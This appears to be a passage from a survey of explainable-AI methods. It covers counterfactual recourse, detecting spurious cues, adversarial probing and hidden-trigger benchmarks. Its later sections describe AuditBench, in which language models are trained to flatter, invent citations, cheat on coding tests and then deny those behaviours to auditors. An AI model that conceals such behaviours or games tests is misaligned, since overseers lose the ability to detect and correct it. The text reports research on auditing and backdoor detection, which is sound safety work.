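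The comparison with the remaining features is somewhat unfair. In the German data, it compares changing a single feature with changing 17 together, and a feature can hardly be sufficient when the 19 others can all change. The results are still a good reason not to read "most important" as "enough to change the decision". The rankings contained some relevant information, since features with higher attributions generally had higher necessity.

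Features can also be ranked by how often they change across a set of counterfactuals. On the German data, DiCE's scores had a correlation below 0.25 with those from LIME and SHAP. The two features that DiCE changed most often, in 98% of cases, were only 13th and 18th in LIME's ranking. Mothilal and Tan also examined a model that predicts hospital admission from more than 200 features. DiCE pointed to the triage measurements, LIME to the patient's main complaint and SHAP to demographic features.

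Ge, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Evaluation for Explainable AI*, test whether attributions are faithful by changing only the features that an attribution method has selected. Their score is the share of cases in which the decision changes, divided by the average size of the change to the features. A high score means that small changes to those features often alter the decision. Changing features avoids a problem with deleting them. If a positive review and a negative one differ only in the words "good" and "bad", deleting those words leaves two identical texts, and the explanation must fail the test for one of them. On a logistic regression, whose true weights were known, the score agreed with those weights better than most existing measures did. But the score would be zero for the applicant's income, because it too measures necessity.

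### Counterfactuals that no training data supports

The nearest accepted input may be unlike any example the model was trained on. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual has to be possible as well as close to the original input. The same search can also produce adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool the model.

Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, call a counterfactual justified if a continuous path connects it to a training example that the model classifies correctly, and the model gives the same decision at every point on the path. An unjustified counterfactual lies in a region with the same decision throughout but no such example. Suppose the lender replaced its rules with a forest of decision trees, and the forest happened to accept incomes between $33,000 and $34,000 when the debt was exactly zero, although no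 past customer was like that. "Earn $1,000 more and clear your debt" would then be true of the model, but only because of an accident of training.

Their test for such pockets works as follows:

1. Find the nearest training example that the model correctly places in the other class, and draw a ball around the original case that just reaches it.
2. Sample many points inside the ball and keep those to which the model gives the other class.
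3. Link points that are less than a small distance ε apart. Any group that includes the training example is justified.
4. For the remaining groups, search further out for links to other correctly classified training examples. Groups that never connect to one are unjustified.

In one illustration, a forest of only three trees correctly classified 98% of test points drawn from two interlocking crescents, but the researchers still found an unjustified pocket right beside the case they were explaining. They report that the risk was high on several datasets and that most existing counterfactual methods could not distinguish justified counterfactuals from unjustified ones. The test needs the training data, so a refused applicant cannot run it. Passing it is also a fairly weak guarantee, because the path can be long and the counterfactual may still describe a person unlike anyone in the data.

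*From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) distinguishes two requirements. Plausibility means the final combination of features is realistic, and feasibility means the person could carry out the action that leads to it. A 30-year-old with a doctorate is plausible, but someone who has just left school can't become one within a month.

### Changing an input and taking an action

Recourse is a change that a person could make to obtain a better decision. A counterfactual changes only selected values on the application form, whereas a real action can have side effects. Suppose the refused applicant pays their debt down to $10,000 and finds a new job that pays $40,000. Their years in the job fall to zero, so they score 65 instead of the 67 that the counterfactual predicted. They still get the loan, but by a smaller margin.

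In other cases the side effects defeat the advice. Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, imagine a lender that grants a loan if a person's income exceeds their spending by at least 1 unit. Someone with an income of 1 and spending of 0.5 seems to need 0.5 more income. But people who earn more also spend more, say by α for each extra unit of income. The person's surplus then grows by only 1 − α per unit, and the income they need to add is

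δ = 0.5 / (1 − α)

If α is 0.5, they need a full extra unit, and following the original advice would leave them with a surplus of only 0.75. If α is 1 or more, no rise in income will be enough.

König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, compare three ways of giving advice:

| Method | What it looks for | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual explanation | The nearest changed input | The model accepts that input |
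| Causal recourse | The cheapest action | After the action and its side effects, the model will probably accept the person |
| Improvement-focused causal recourse | The cheapest action | After the action and its side effects, the person will probably be qualified |

Both causal methods require knowledge of how the features affect one another. Wachter and colleagues deliberately did without it, arguing that accurate causal models are hard to build and to explain to lay people, and that someone who only wants to check their file for errors doesn't need one. That argument holds for contesting a decision, but not for advising a person to change jobs.

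Even a correct causal model can't guarantee the result of a second application. Plečko and colleagues give the example of a student who fails an exam and is advised to attend office hours before retaking it. The student's ability will be much the same the second time, but their sleep and stress may differ. Earlier causal methods assumed that all such unobserved conditions stayed fixed. Plečko and colleagues let some of them change, and recommend collecting data on the same people before and after they act, which would show how well the advice works.

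### When many people follow the advice

Advice can also fail because other people follow it. Suppose the lender can fund only 40 loans for every 100 applications. If many refused applicants reach 65 or 67 points, more than 40 in every 100 will pass the old threshold of 60, and the lender might raise it to 66. It would then refuse the applicant who changed jobs and scored 65, even though they did everything it suggested. Someone who made the same changes but got the higher income from their existing employer would score 67 and get the loan.

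*Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition* (Jabbari, 2026) simulated this on four real datasets about income and credit and two synthetic ones. The scoring model never changed, but after people acted on the advice they received, the decision-maker moved the threshold to keep accepting the same share of applicants, normally 40%. Each person had an effort budget, measured as the distance they could move their features.

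Advising everyone to aim for the original threshold required effort from them but barely improved their chances compared with doing nothing. This is largely because the number of places is fixed, so a refused person can get in only if someone else loses a place. If 40 of 100 applicants are accepted, at most 40 of the 60 refused could later get in, even if they displaced everyone originally accepted.

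Jabbari proposes anticipating the new threshold by setting a higher target and sometimes advising only some of the people who could reach it. A single higher target for everyone usually worked well for the effort required when the aim was a low or moderate success rate. Personal targets achieved the highest success rates but required more effort. In one test on income data with a large effort budget, personal targets got 51.4% of the refused people accepted with an average effort of 1.11, while a common target did about as well with an effort of 0.61.

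Choosing whom to advise can prevent wasted effort. In one synthetic population, extending the advice to everyone who could reach their target raised the average effort required from 0.148 to 0.223, but raised the success rate only from 13.9% to 14.4%. Choosing whom to advise also raises questions of fairness. On one income dataset, the method advised 83.9% of the eligible men and 66.7% of the eligible women, and men's chances of acceptance improved about twice as much as women's. Jabbari had not made equality a goal of the method.

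*Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (2025) addresses the same problem over repeated rounds of applications. It trains the system that gives the advice to account for how that advice will affect later applicants and thresholds.

### Improving the score or improving the outcome

Lenders also retrain their models, and the advice can change what the new model learns. Suppose many applicants reduce their recorded debt by borrowing from relatives. Their scores rise, but they are no more likely to repay. Low recorded debt then becomes a worse predictor of repayment, and the lender may drop the 20-point bonus for it. An application that used to score 67 would then score 47, below the unchanged threshold of 60.

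König and colleagues explain such failures by separating the causes of being qualified from its effects. In their example, a company predicts who will be a good software engineer. A master's degree is a cause, because studying teaches people to program. Activity on the code-sharing site GitHub is an effect, because good programmers tend to post code there. But anyone can use a tool to fake daily contributions. If the company advises applicants to increase their GitHub activity, many will do it without becoming better programmers, and a retrained model will no longer use that activity to predict who is qualified.

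To measure the damage, the researchers built five artificial settings and one based on real data about college students' grades. Each had one cause and one effect of the outcome. They generated advice for 5,000 rejected people in each artificial setting and 1,000 in the college setting, and simulated what would happen if everyone followed it. They then retrained the model on data in which a third of the records came from people who had followed the advice, and repeated the whole procedure ten times. The table shows how many percentage points the acceptance rate of people who had followed the advice fell when the new model replaced the old one.

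| Setting | Counterfactual explanation | Causal recourse | Improvement-focused recourse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, additive noise | 94 | 93 | 0 |
| Linear, multiplicative noise | 85 | 85 | 0 |
| Nonlinear, additive noise | 88 | 87 | 0 |
| Nonlinear, multiplicative noise | 1 | 16 | 0 |
| Cubic | 98 | 98 | 0 |
| College grades | 81 | 81 | 0 |

The figures for the two causal methods come from the versions that tailor their estimates to the individual. Accounting for side effects did not protect causal recourse, because it is still designed to change the model's decision and will recommend faking the effect if that takes less effort.

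The researchers deliberately made the effect easier to change than the cause, so the table shows what happens when advice targets an effect, not how often real advice does so. They also supplied the methods with the full causal relationships, which a real lender would not know. Within those limits, the difference is too large and consistent to dismiss, although in one setting retraining did little harm to people who had followed a counterfactual.

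König and colleagues recommend advising people to change only the causes of the outcome. Their theory shows that this isn't always enough. Suppose a hidden trait, autonomy, is spread evenly between 0 and 1. People with a degree are qualified if their autonomy is above 0.45, and people without one if it is above 0.55. Among people without a degree, only those who are qualified are active on GitHub, but everyone with a degree is active. The model therefore rejects only people with no degree and no activity, all of whom have an autonomy of 0.55 or less.

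If these people all get degrees, only the 18% between 0.45 and 0.55 become qualified. Among the original degree holders, 55% were qualified. When a fifth of the new training data comes from people who followed the advice, the qualified share of all degree holders falls to about 43%. A model that accepts people who are more likely than not to be qualified would now reject everyone with a degree. König and colleagues prove that advice about causes remains valid under certain assumptions, for example if the hidden influences are drawn afresh before the second application.

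*The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proposes designing the model and the advice together. The lender trains a model, works out how people would respond to its advice, retrains on the resulting data, and repeats until the model stops changing. Advice based on the final model stays valid after people respond to it, because retraining on their responses produces the same model.

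They tested this on partly synthetic loan data and on the records of 30,000 credit card clients in Taiwan, with simulated responses to the advice. The stable model had lower prediction error after people responded than a model trained only on the original data, and its advantage grew as the responses became stronger. But on the loan data, full retraining never converged when the responses were strong, so the researchers had to use many small updates instead. The method also assumes that the lender knows how the features affect one another and repayment. A lender without that knowledge could still promise to honour its advice until a stated date and bear the cost of any mistakes.

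## Checking whether a model relies on a misleading cue

An engineer debugging a model wants to find out whether the model is faulty. Suppose she receives a network that estimates the age of children's bones from X-rays of their hands. One hospital prints a tag in the corner of its X-rays, and most of its patients in the training data are young, so the network may have learned to use the tag instead of the bones. Ordinary testing won't reveal this if the test images come from the same collection, because the tag predicts the answer there too.

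If the engineer already suspects the tag, she can add it to some X-rays and see whether the outputs change. Otherwise, she has to notice something odd in the explanations, which is much harder.

### Networks with planted cues

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation*, tested explanation methods in both situations. They used hand X-rays sorted into five stages of development, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They added a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background to the training images of a single class, such as "pre-puberty".

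They then checked that the networks had learned to rely on these cues. They took images that lacked the cue and that the network did not assign to the cue's class, added the cue, and calculated

reliance score = share of these images that the network now assigns to the cue's class

If adding the tag makes a network reclassify 180 of 200 such X-rays as "pre-puberty", its score is 0.9. Networks that scored above 0.85 counted as affected. Normal networks had to score below 0.1 for every class and all three cues.

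The researchers used three measures to compare the explanations:

- The known-cue measure compares an affected network's explanation of an image containing the cue with an ideal explanation that highlights only the cue. A high value is good.
- The cause-for-concern measure compares the explanations of an affected and a normal network for images without the cue. If they look alike, nothing will alert an engineer who doesn't know about the cue.
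- The false-alarm measure makes the same comparison for images that contain the cue. A high value means that a normal network can appear to rely on it. A variant compares the normal network's explanation with the ideal one for an affected network.

For heatmaps, all of these are values of a visual similarity index. Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2–0.4 as weak, 0.5–0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high.

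### Heatmaps of tags and blur

They tested the gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals on the way back through the network. These are the results for the hand X-rays:

| Measure and cue | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known cue, tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
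| Known cue, blur | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Cause for concern, tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Cause for concern, blur | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| False alarm, tag | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| False alarm, blur | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| False alarm against the ideal, tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

The heatmaps of affected networks highlighted the tag, with known-cue values of 0.47–0.76 on the knee X-rays and 0.71–0.88 on the dogs. For the blur, no method exceeded 0.35 on any of the three tasks.

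But the heatmaps of normal networks highlighted the tag too. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient matched the tag slightly better for normal networks (0.76) than for affected ones (0.71). As in Clark and colleagues' experiment with watermarks, a bright patch over the cue is weak evidence that the network relies on it.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that an unknown cue would not show up in heatmaps of images that lack it. Their numbers support this less clearly than their text suggests. For the tag, three of the four methods had cause-for-concern values of only 0.32–0.42 across the tasks, so the heatmaps of affected and normal networks did differ, though those of two normal networks might too. An engineer also has no normal network for comparison, so she could easily look at the affected network's heatmaps and see nothing wrong.

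### Concept activation

The concept method in the study was TCAV, by Kim and colleagues. To test whether a network uses the tag, the engineer would do the following:

1. Collect images that contain the tag and others that don't.
2. Run them through the network and record the activations, h, at one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. Its weights form a vector, v, that points towards "tag".
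4. For each image in a class k, calculate the sensitivity S = ∇f_k(h) · v, where f_k is the network's score for that class and ∇ is its gradient with respect to the activations. If S is positive, a small move towards "tag" raises the score.

The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which S is positive. Adebayo and colleagues trained the linear classifier 100 times to rule out chance results. They tested the planted cues as well as parts of the hand that a radiologist would examine, such as the wrist and the finger joints.

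TCAV's scores for the tag and stripe concepts showed that the affected networks relied on those cues, but TCAV missed reliance on the blur even with blur as a tested concept. The scores for parts of the hand did not differ significantly between affected and normal networks for any cue, so an engineer who doesn't think to test for the tag gets no warning from the other concepts. However, TCAV produced fewer false alarms than the heatmaps.

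Software such as ACE can also propose concepts by cutting images into segments and grouping similar ones. When the researchers tried ACE's segmentation step, it isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

### Influential training examples

Retraining a network without each training image in turn would usually take too much computation, as *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) notes. Koh and Liang's influence functions estimate the effect instead:

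I(x_t, x_i) = −∇ℓ(x_t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(x_i)

Here x_t is the test image, x_i is a training image, and ℓ is the loss, a measure of the network's error. The gradients measure how each image's loss changes with the network's parameters, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. The result estimates how the test image's loss would change if the training image counted slightly more in training. A negative value means the training image helped reduce that loss.

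These influence estimates can be inaccurate for deep networks, so Adebayo and colleagues trained linear models to imitate their networks and calculated influence in the linear models instead. The linear models' outputs had a correlation of 0.87 with the networks' outputs, so the influence rankings describe a close imitation of each network.

When a test image contained the cue, more of the top-ranked training images also contained it if the network was affected. This worked for all three cues, including the blur, but the engineer has to choose a test image that contains the cue and then notice what the training images have in common. A widely used quality check measures the share of top-ranked images that belong to the test image's class. This share rose in affected networks, so the check could make a faulty network look more trustworthy.

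Training images can also reveal a cue that is missing from the test image. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a network learned to recognise sheep by a red patch in the training images, then mistook a sheep without the patch for a cow. A heatmap of the test image could not highlight the missing patch. The researchers instead found the most influential training image and mapped which of its pixels mattered, and the map highlighted the patch. A blurred background might be harder to recognise as the cue than a red patch, even when highlighted.

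### The blinded study

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to assess models that classify dog breeds. Only some participants learned beforehand that the model might rely on a misleading cue. All participants saw the model's outputs, alone or with one type of explanation, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend using the model. The table gives the median ratings.

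| What participants saw | Normal model, not warned | Normal model, warned | Affected model, not warned | Affected model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the TCAV group that had a warning rejected the affected model, with a median of 2.

Among people who received no warning, all three types of explanation did lower the rating of the affected model from 4 to 3. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, the normal model still got 4. Influential examples lowered both ratings, so they made people more doubtful without helping them tell the models apart. A rating of 3 is neutral, though, so an engineer who gave it might still approve the model.

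Thirty of the participants were machine-learning researchers, 21 were practitioners, and 52 had no familiarity with machine learning. The study is good evidence that these explanations don't make a hidden cue obvious, but specialists with more time might do better.

### What a classifier can find in the same explanations

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replaced the person with a classifier, as SimEvals do, to test whether explanations contain signs of a cue that people miss. They planted a small square, a stripe or random noise in pictures of simple shapes. For each cue, they trained 100 affected and 100 normal networks. The classifier learned from the explanations of 70 networks of each kind, then judged explanations from the other 60, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

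| Explanation | Accuracy on flat shapes (dSprites) | Accuracy on three-dimensional shapes (3dshapes) |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps from integrated gradients | 72–83% | 99–100% |
| Influential training examples | 80–89% | 68–87% |
| Extracted concepts | 71–74% | 57–72% |

The classifier was often right even for pictures that lacked the cue and belonged to other classes. On the three-dimensional shapes, it correctly classified 98–100% of the heatmaps for these pictures, although people could see no obvious sign of a fault in the heatmaps.

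Cardozo and colleagues also criticise the 2022 similarity measures. They made artificial heatmaps for a toy task, some ideal and others pure noise. The known-cue measure was 1.00 for the ideal heatmaps and 0.97 for the noise, and the cause-for-concern measure was 0.99 for the ideal heatmaps and 1.00 for the noise. Their classifier was right 82% of the time with the ideal heatmaps and 51% with the noise. The measures scored ideal heatmaps and noise almost the same, which is a serious weakness and a good reason to give more weight to the study with people.

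However, the classifier learned from 70 networks with the same cue on the same task, an advantage that an engineer looking for an unknown cue doesn't have. The result shows that explanations can contain information that people don't see, but it doesn't provide a way to extract that information when nobody knows what the fault is.

### Testing a suspected cue

For a suspected, visible cue, the evidence supports changing the input before looking at any explanation. Adebayo and colleagues themselves needed such a test to establish which networks were affected. The engineer with the hand X-rays could proceed as follows:

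1. Take X-rays that have no tag and that the network does not call "pre-puberty". Paste in the tag and count how many outputs change to "pre-puberty".
2. Paste a plain patch of the same size into the same place. If just as many outputs change, the tag itself is not the reason.
3. Cover the tag on X-rays that have one and see whether accuracy falls.
4. If an explanation is still needed, use an X-ray with the tag and explain the score for "pre-puberty", the class that the tag predicts. For TCAV, test "tag" as a concept for that class. Where possible, make the same explanation for a network trained without the tag.

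Bilodeau and colleagues' impossibility theorem is another reason to start with direct queries. The fourth step follows Adebayo and colleagues' guidance, and the comparison network guards against the false alarms they found.

Some suspected cues cannot be pasted into an image. For example, networks can predict a patient's sex from a brain scan, but clinicians generally cannot identify the features that make this possible. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) test whether a diagnostic network relies on such features by training two more networks. One makes the same diagnosis but learns from data balanced by sex, and the other predicts sex. For each network, the researchers divide every heatmap into regions, rank the regions by importance, and combine the rankings over the test set. If the original network's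 ranking is closer to the sex predictor's than the balanced network's is, that is evidence that the original network relies on sex-related features.

Heatmap-based measures tested on face photographs, chest X-rays and brain scans responded to how strongly sex and the label were associated in the training data. Heatmaps are therefore useful for checking whether a model relies on a cue that nobody can see, but the engineer must already suspect the cue and have it labelled. The evidence is also only correlational.

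### Searching without a suspect

An engineer who has no particular cue in mind can look for patterns across many explanations. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) groups similar heatmaps, and an unusual group may reveal a cue that its images share. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) applied SpRAy and related methods to networks trained on medical data with planted and naturally occurring cues. In pictures of skin lesions, grouping the heatmaps revealed a black circle, like the edge of a microscope's view, that was always in the same place, but it missed rulers, whose position varied. Grouping the importance scores of the network's internal features revealed both cues.

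In the experiments, at least one method exposed each cue, but no method was best for all of them. The researchers knew which cues to expect, whereas an engineer would have to decide whether an unusual group reflects a fault or a rare but valid medical sign. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) found that SpRAy worked poorly with complex features and with data in which very few images broke the misleading pattern.

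Language models can now do some of the work of interpreting explanations. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) trained sound classifiers on clips in which a target sound always occurred with another sound, such as applause with laughter. They masked short stretches of each clip to find which ones most affected the classifier's output, and kept only those. Six audio-language models described what remained, and another language model listed the ideas that recurred across 30 clips per class. The researchers kept an idea if at least three of the six audio-language models had produced it.

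Tests on clips without the second sound showed that four of the five classifiers had learned to rely on it. The method clearly named three of these cues: laughter, male speech and speech. For the fourth, wind in recordings of birds, it produced only "continuous sound". It named no planted cue for the fifth classifier or for classifiers trained on clean clips, although it described some applause as an "explosion". These results are much closer to what an engineer needs than the 2022 results, because nobody told the language models which cue to find. But the experiment used only five pairs of sounds, and the clips contained the cue, so it didn't repeat the harder test with clean inputs.

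AI agents can also fail to use what an explanation contains. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave an agent 56 language models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. With ordinary conversation alone, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of its attempts. Its best tool, which generated varied texts for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read or changed the model's activations did less well. On the models trained most thoroughly to conceal their behaviour, these tools made the agent slightly worse on average.

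In one case, the target model cheated on programming problems by writing code that only passed the given tests. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into more interpretable features, surfaced features about the input and output formats of programming problems. The agent still asked only general questions about coding and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a "tool-to-agent gap" and expect it may narrow as agents improve. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (2026) proposes using a language model in place of a human programmer to compare explanations, but raises the question of whether the two are similar enough for the results to be useful.

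An agent can experiment on the model directly instead of using explanations. The agent in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a cue, generates or edits pictures to test it, and revises its conclusion if the outputs don't fit. On 130 vision models with built-in dependencies, its conclusions predicted the models' outputs better than the conclusions of agents that did not check their own. It also found that YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, relied on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. In ten further models with two cues each, it found both cues in 80% of those that required both together, but in only 20% of those that responded to either one alone, where it tended to stop after finding the first.

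*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) searches for possible cues automatically, then applies the kind of direct test that works for a suspected cue. A language model proposes patterns in a text dataset and writes each as a short program. The method keeps the patterns that are statistically associated with a label, then has a language model edit the pattern out of each text without changing the right answer. If the classifier's output changes, the classifier was relying on the pattern. The researchers tested two classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, that judge whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. The edits showed that BERT relied on nine of ten candidate cues and RoBERTa on only six. RoBERTa did not rely on the cues for contradiction that BERT used, although both had learned from the same data.

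## Searching for unknown failures by adversarial probing

Attributions and counterfactual explanations start from an existing input, so however faithful they are, they can't reveal a fault that depends on a feature missing from all the available inputs. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives this as one reason why interpretability tools have found comparatively few previously unknown bugs. It adds that someone who does have data containing the relevant feature may learn just as much by looking directly at how the model handles it. Adversarial probing searches for these faults by creating or selecting new inputs.

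The loan model gives a customer with five years in the job and $8,000 of debt a score of 40 if their income is $39,999 and 75 if it is $40,000, so one dollar of income determines whether they get the loan. The refused applicant's explanations don't show this jump. Income's Shapley value of −25 points is an average, so it doesn't show a threshold. The nearest accepted application, with an income of $40,000 and a debt of $10,000, is at the threshold, but it doesn't show that the score jumps by 35 points there instead of rising gradually.

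### The steps of a search

A tester who knew nothing about the cliff could find it like this:

1. Define the failure precisely enough for a person or a program to recognise it. Here, a failure is a decision that changes when income changes by $1.
2. Choose which inputs to search. The tester fixes the years in the job at five and the debt at $8,000, and allows any whole-dollar income from $20,000 to $60,000.
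3. Search. The model refuses the lowest income and accepts the highest. The tester tries the income halfway between them, keeps the half whose two ends get different decisions, and repeats. After at most 18 queries, the two ends are $39,999 and $40,000.
4. Check that the finding is real. The tester runs both applications again and asks whether customers could submit them. They could, since rounding a monthly salary can change a yearly income by more than a dollar.
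5. Generalise the finding into a rule by changing the other features. The same dollar decides the loan for any number of years in the job, provided the debt is at most $10,000. With more debt, the extra dollar still adds 15 points but never brings the score to 60.

The first two steps limit what the search can find. This search changed only income, so it missed a second cliff. A customer with five years in the job and an income of $45,000 scores 75 with a debt of $10,000 but 55 with $10,001.

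The search method also depends on the goal. Stanford AI Lab's *black box safety validation* separates three goals: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. Repeated halving serves only the first. The other two require a model of how often each input occurs, such as how many customers earn almost exactly $40,000. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) reviews search methods for safety-critical autonomous systems, where a failure may require a sequence of events.

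The space of all pictures and questions cannot be searched by halving, so for larger models another model often does the searching. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* describes a 2026 system in which a questioner model learns by trial and error to ask questions that a target model answers wrongly, with a verifier model supplying the reward. The system then generalises from the failures by sorting them according to the skills the questions require.

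Generalising too early can produce false rules. Li and colleagues' agent for vision models first concluded that one model detected teddy bears best in educational settings. It then generated pictures of teddy bears with and without such settings and compared the model's scores. Pictures of a child interacting with the bear scored highest, so the agent narrowed its conclusion.

A genuine failure can also have little to do with ordinary use. Casper's group generated artificial patches that, when pasted into pictures of clothing, made a classifier identify traffic-related objects such as a fire engine. These patches usually worked on more than half of the pictures. The group then tried patches from natural images that produced similar activations in the network, but only one of 1,000 worked on at least half of the pictures. Natural patches worked better when the two classes were similar. For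 example, pasting a cat onto an envelope could make the network classify the envelope as a carton.

### Adversarial examples and counterfactuals

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually only slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. The usual way to make one is almost the same as Wachter and colleagues' search for a counterfactual. Both look for a small change to the input that brings the output close to a chosen target, as Freiesleben (2020) points out in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*.

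Wachter and colleagues called an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name". Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, agree that the two are formally equivalent, but argue that they differ in what their features mean to people, who can understand a change in income but not a change in a thousand separate pixels. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, identify conditions under which popular methods for generating counterfactuals and adversarial examples are equivalent, and derive limits on how much their results can differ.

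Freiesleben objects that the same search can return two different kinds of thing. On his definitions, a counterfactual is the nearest input that gets a different output. An adversarial example x′ only has to be within some chosen distance ε of the original input x, but its output f(x′) has to be wrong:

d(x, x′) < ε, f(x′) ≠ f(x) and f(x′) ≠ the true answer for x′

He imagines a classifier that is always right. Changing a picture of a 3 until the classifier answers "9" would then produce a picture that really shows a 9. The new picture is a counterfactual, but the classifier has no adversarial examples because it is never fooled. The argument is convincing and compatible with Pawelczyk and colleagues' results, which concern the methods, not whether the model's answer is correct.

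| | Counterfactual explanation | Adversarial example |
|---|---|---|
| Usual purpose | Show what a decision depended on or how to change it | Expose or exploit a mistake |
| Permitted changes | Few and realistic, preferably ones the person can make | Any the attacker can make, preferably without anyone noticing |
| New output | Right or wrong | Wrong |

In Freiesleben's loan example, a counterfactual tells an applicant that she would have been accepted if she earned €5,000 more and had one fewer outstanding loan. To trick the bank, she might instead claim two more pets than she has, which the bank is unlikely to check. Counterfactuals and adversarial examples usually differ in their purpose and in the changes they permit, but not always, since an applicant can also use a counterfactual to decide which lie to tell.

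The application at $40,000, just above the cliff, is the nearest accepted one to the application at $39,999, so it is a counterfactual. Two customers who differ by one dollar are almost certainly equally able to repay, so the model is probably wrong about one of them. If both would default, the accepted application is also an adversarial example, but if both would repay, the refusal at $39,999 is the mistake. The tester can't tell which from the scores alone, and needs either repayment records or a definition of failure that doesn't depend on those records, like the one used above.

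Adversarial probing covers more than adversarial examples. A tester may write a new input instead of slightly altering an existing one, or look for behaviour that is unwelcome but not incorrect.

### A benchmark of hidden triggers

To compare tools for finding unknown faults, researchers need faults whose causes they know. Casper and colleagues planted 12 triggers in an image classifier with 1,000 classes by altering or relabelling a small share of its training pictures. The classifier's accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by only 2.9 percentage points. There were four triggers of each kind:

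| Kind of trigger | Example | How often the example worked |
|---|---|---|
| A patch pasted into the picture | A smiley emoji makes the network answer "bullfrog" | 95.8% |
| The style of the whole picture | A texture like elephant skin makes it answer "ice cream" | 100% |
| An object that occurs naturally in the picture | A fork makes it answer "cicada" | 30.8% |

They first tested 16 attribution methods under favourable conditions, giving each method pictures that already contained a patch trigger. A good attribution map would highlight only the patch, so they measured the correlation between each map and the patch's position. Most methods did not clearly beat a simple edge detector. Only occlusion beat it consistently on both networks. LIME and four others beat it slightly on average.

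They then tested nine methods that synthesise inputs without access to pictures containing the triggers. Most of these start with a random image or the output of an image generator, and adjust it repeatedly to raise the network's score for a chosen class. If a fork in an image makes the network classify it as a cicada, maximising the "cicada" score may produce something that looks like a fork. One method, SNAFUE, also looks for natural images that the network represents similarly to the synthetic ones.

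The researchers showed the results to 1,000 people: 100 for each of the nine methods, and another 100 who saw the results of all nine. For each trigger, participants chose from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. No method helped them choose correctly more than half the time, and none worked for the style triggers. Participants who saw all nine sets of results did best, but not by a statistically significant margin.

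These results show that synthesis can recover some information about a trigger even when no available picture contains it. They don't directly show that synthesis works better than attribution, because the researchers scored attribution maps by correlation and synthesised images by people's choices. The task was also easier than real debugging. The researchers aimed the methods at the class each trigger produced, whereas an engineer might have to examine all 1,000 classes, and participants only had to recognise the trigger in a short list.

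The benchmark led to a competition. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) report in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* that one entry beat the earlier record of 49%. Entrants also tried to name four secret triggers, all natural objects, without a list of options. Two of the five entries named all four (a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant), which is better evidence of discovery than the multiple-choice results.

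One of the successful entries, TextCAVs, tests concepts from their names alone, so users don't have to collect example pictures. It ranked concepts by how much more they affected the altered network than they affected a normal network trained for the same task. The other successful entry also used a normal network for comparison, which an engineer may not have. Style triggers remained undiscovered, either because current methods can't interpret them or because people can't recognise them in the results.

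### Auditing language models with an agent

Faults in language models are harder to find, because they may appear only in particular conversations and asking the model about them may produce a denial. In February 2026, Sheshadri and colleagues released AuditBench, a collection of 56 models with hidden behaviours, to test tools for finding such faults. The 14 behaviours include flattering the user, inventing citations, and giving only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic.

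The researchers taught each behaviour to four models, two through example conversations and two through documents that describe it. They then trained every model not to admit the behaviour, using a weaker method for one model in each pair and a stronger one for the other. Before this step, the models taught through documents admitted their behaviour in about 51% of tests, according to Sheshadri and colleagues' own summary. After the stronger training, they did so in about 2%.

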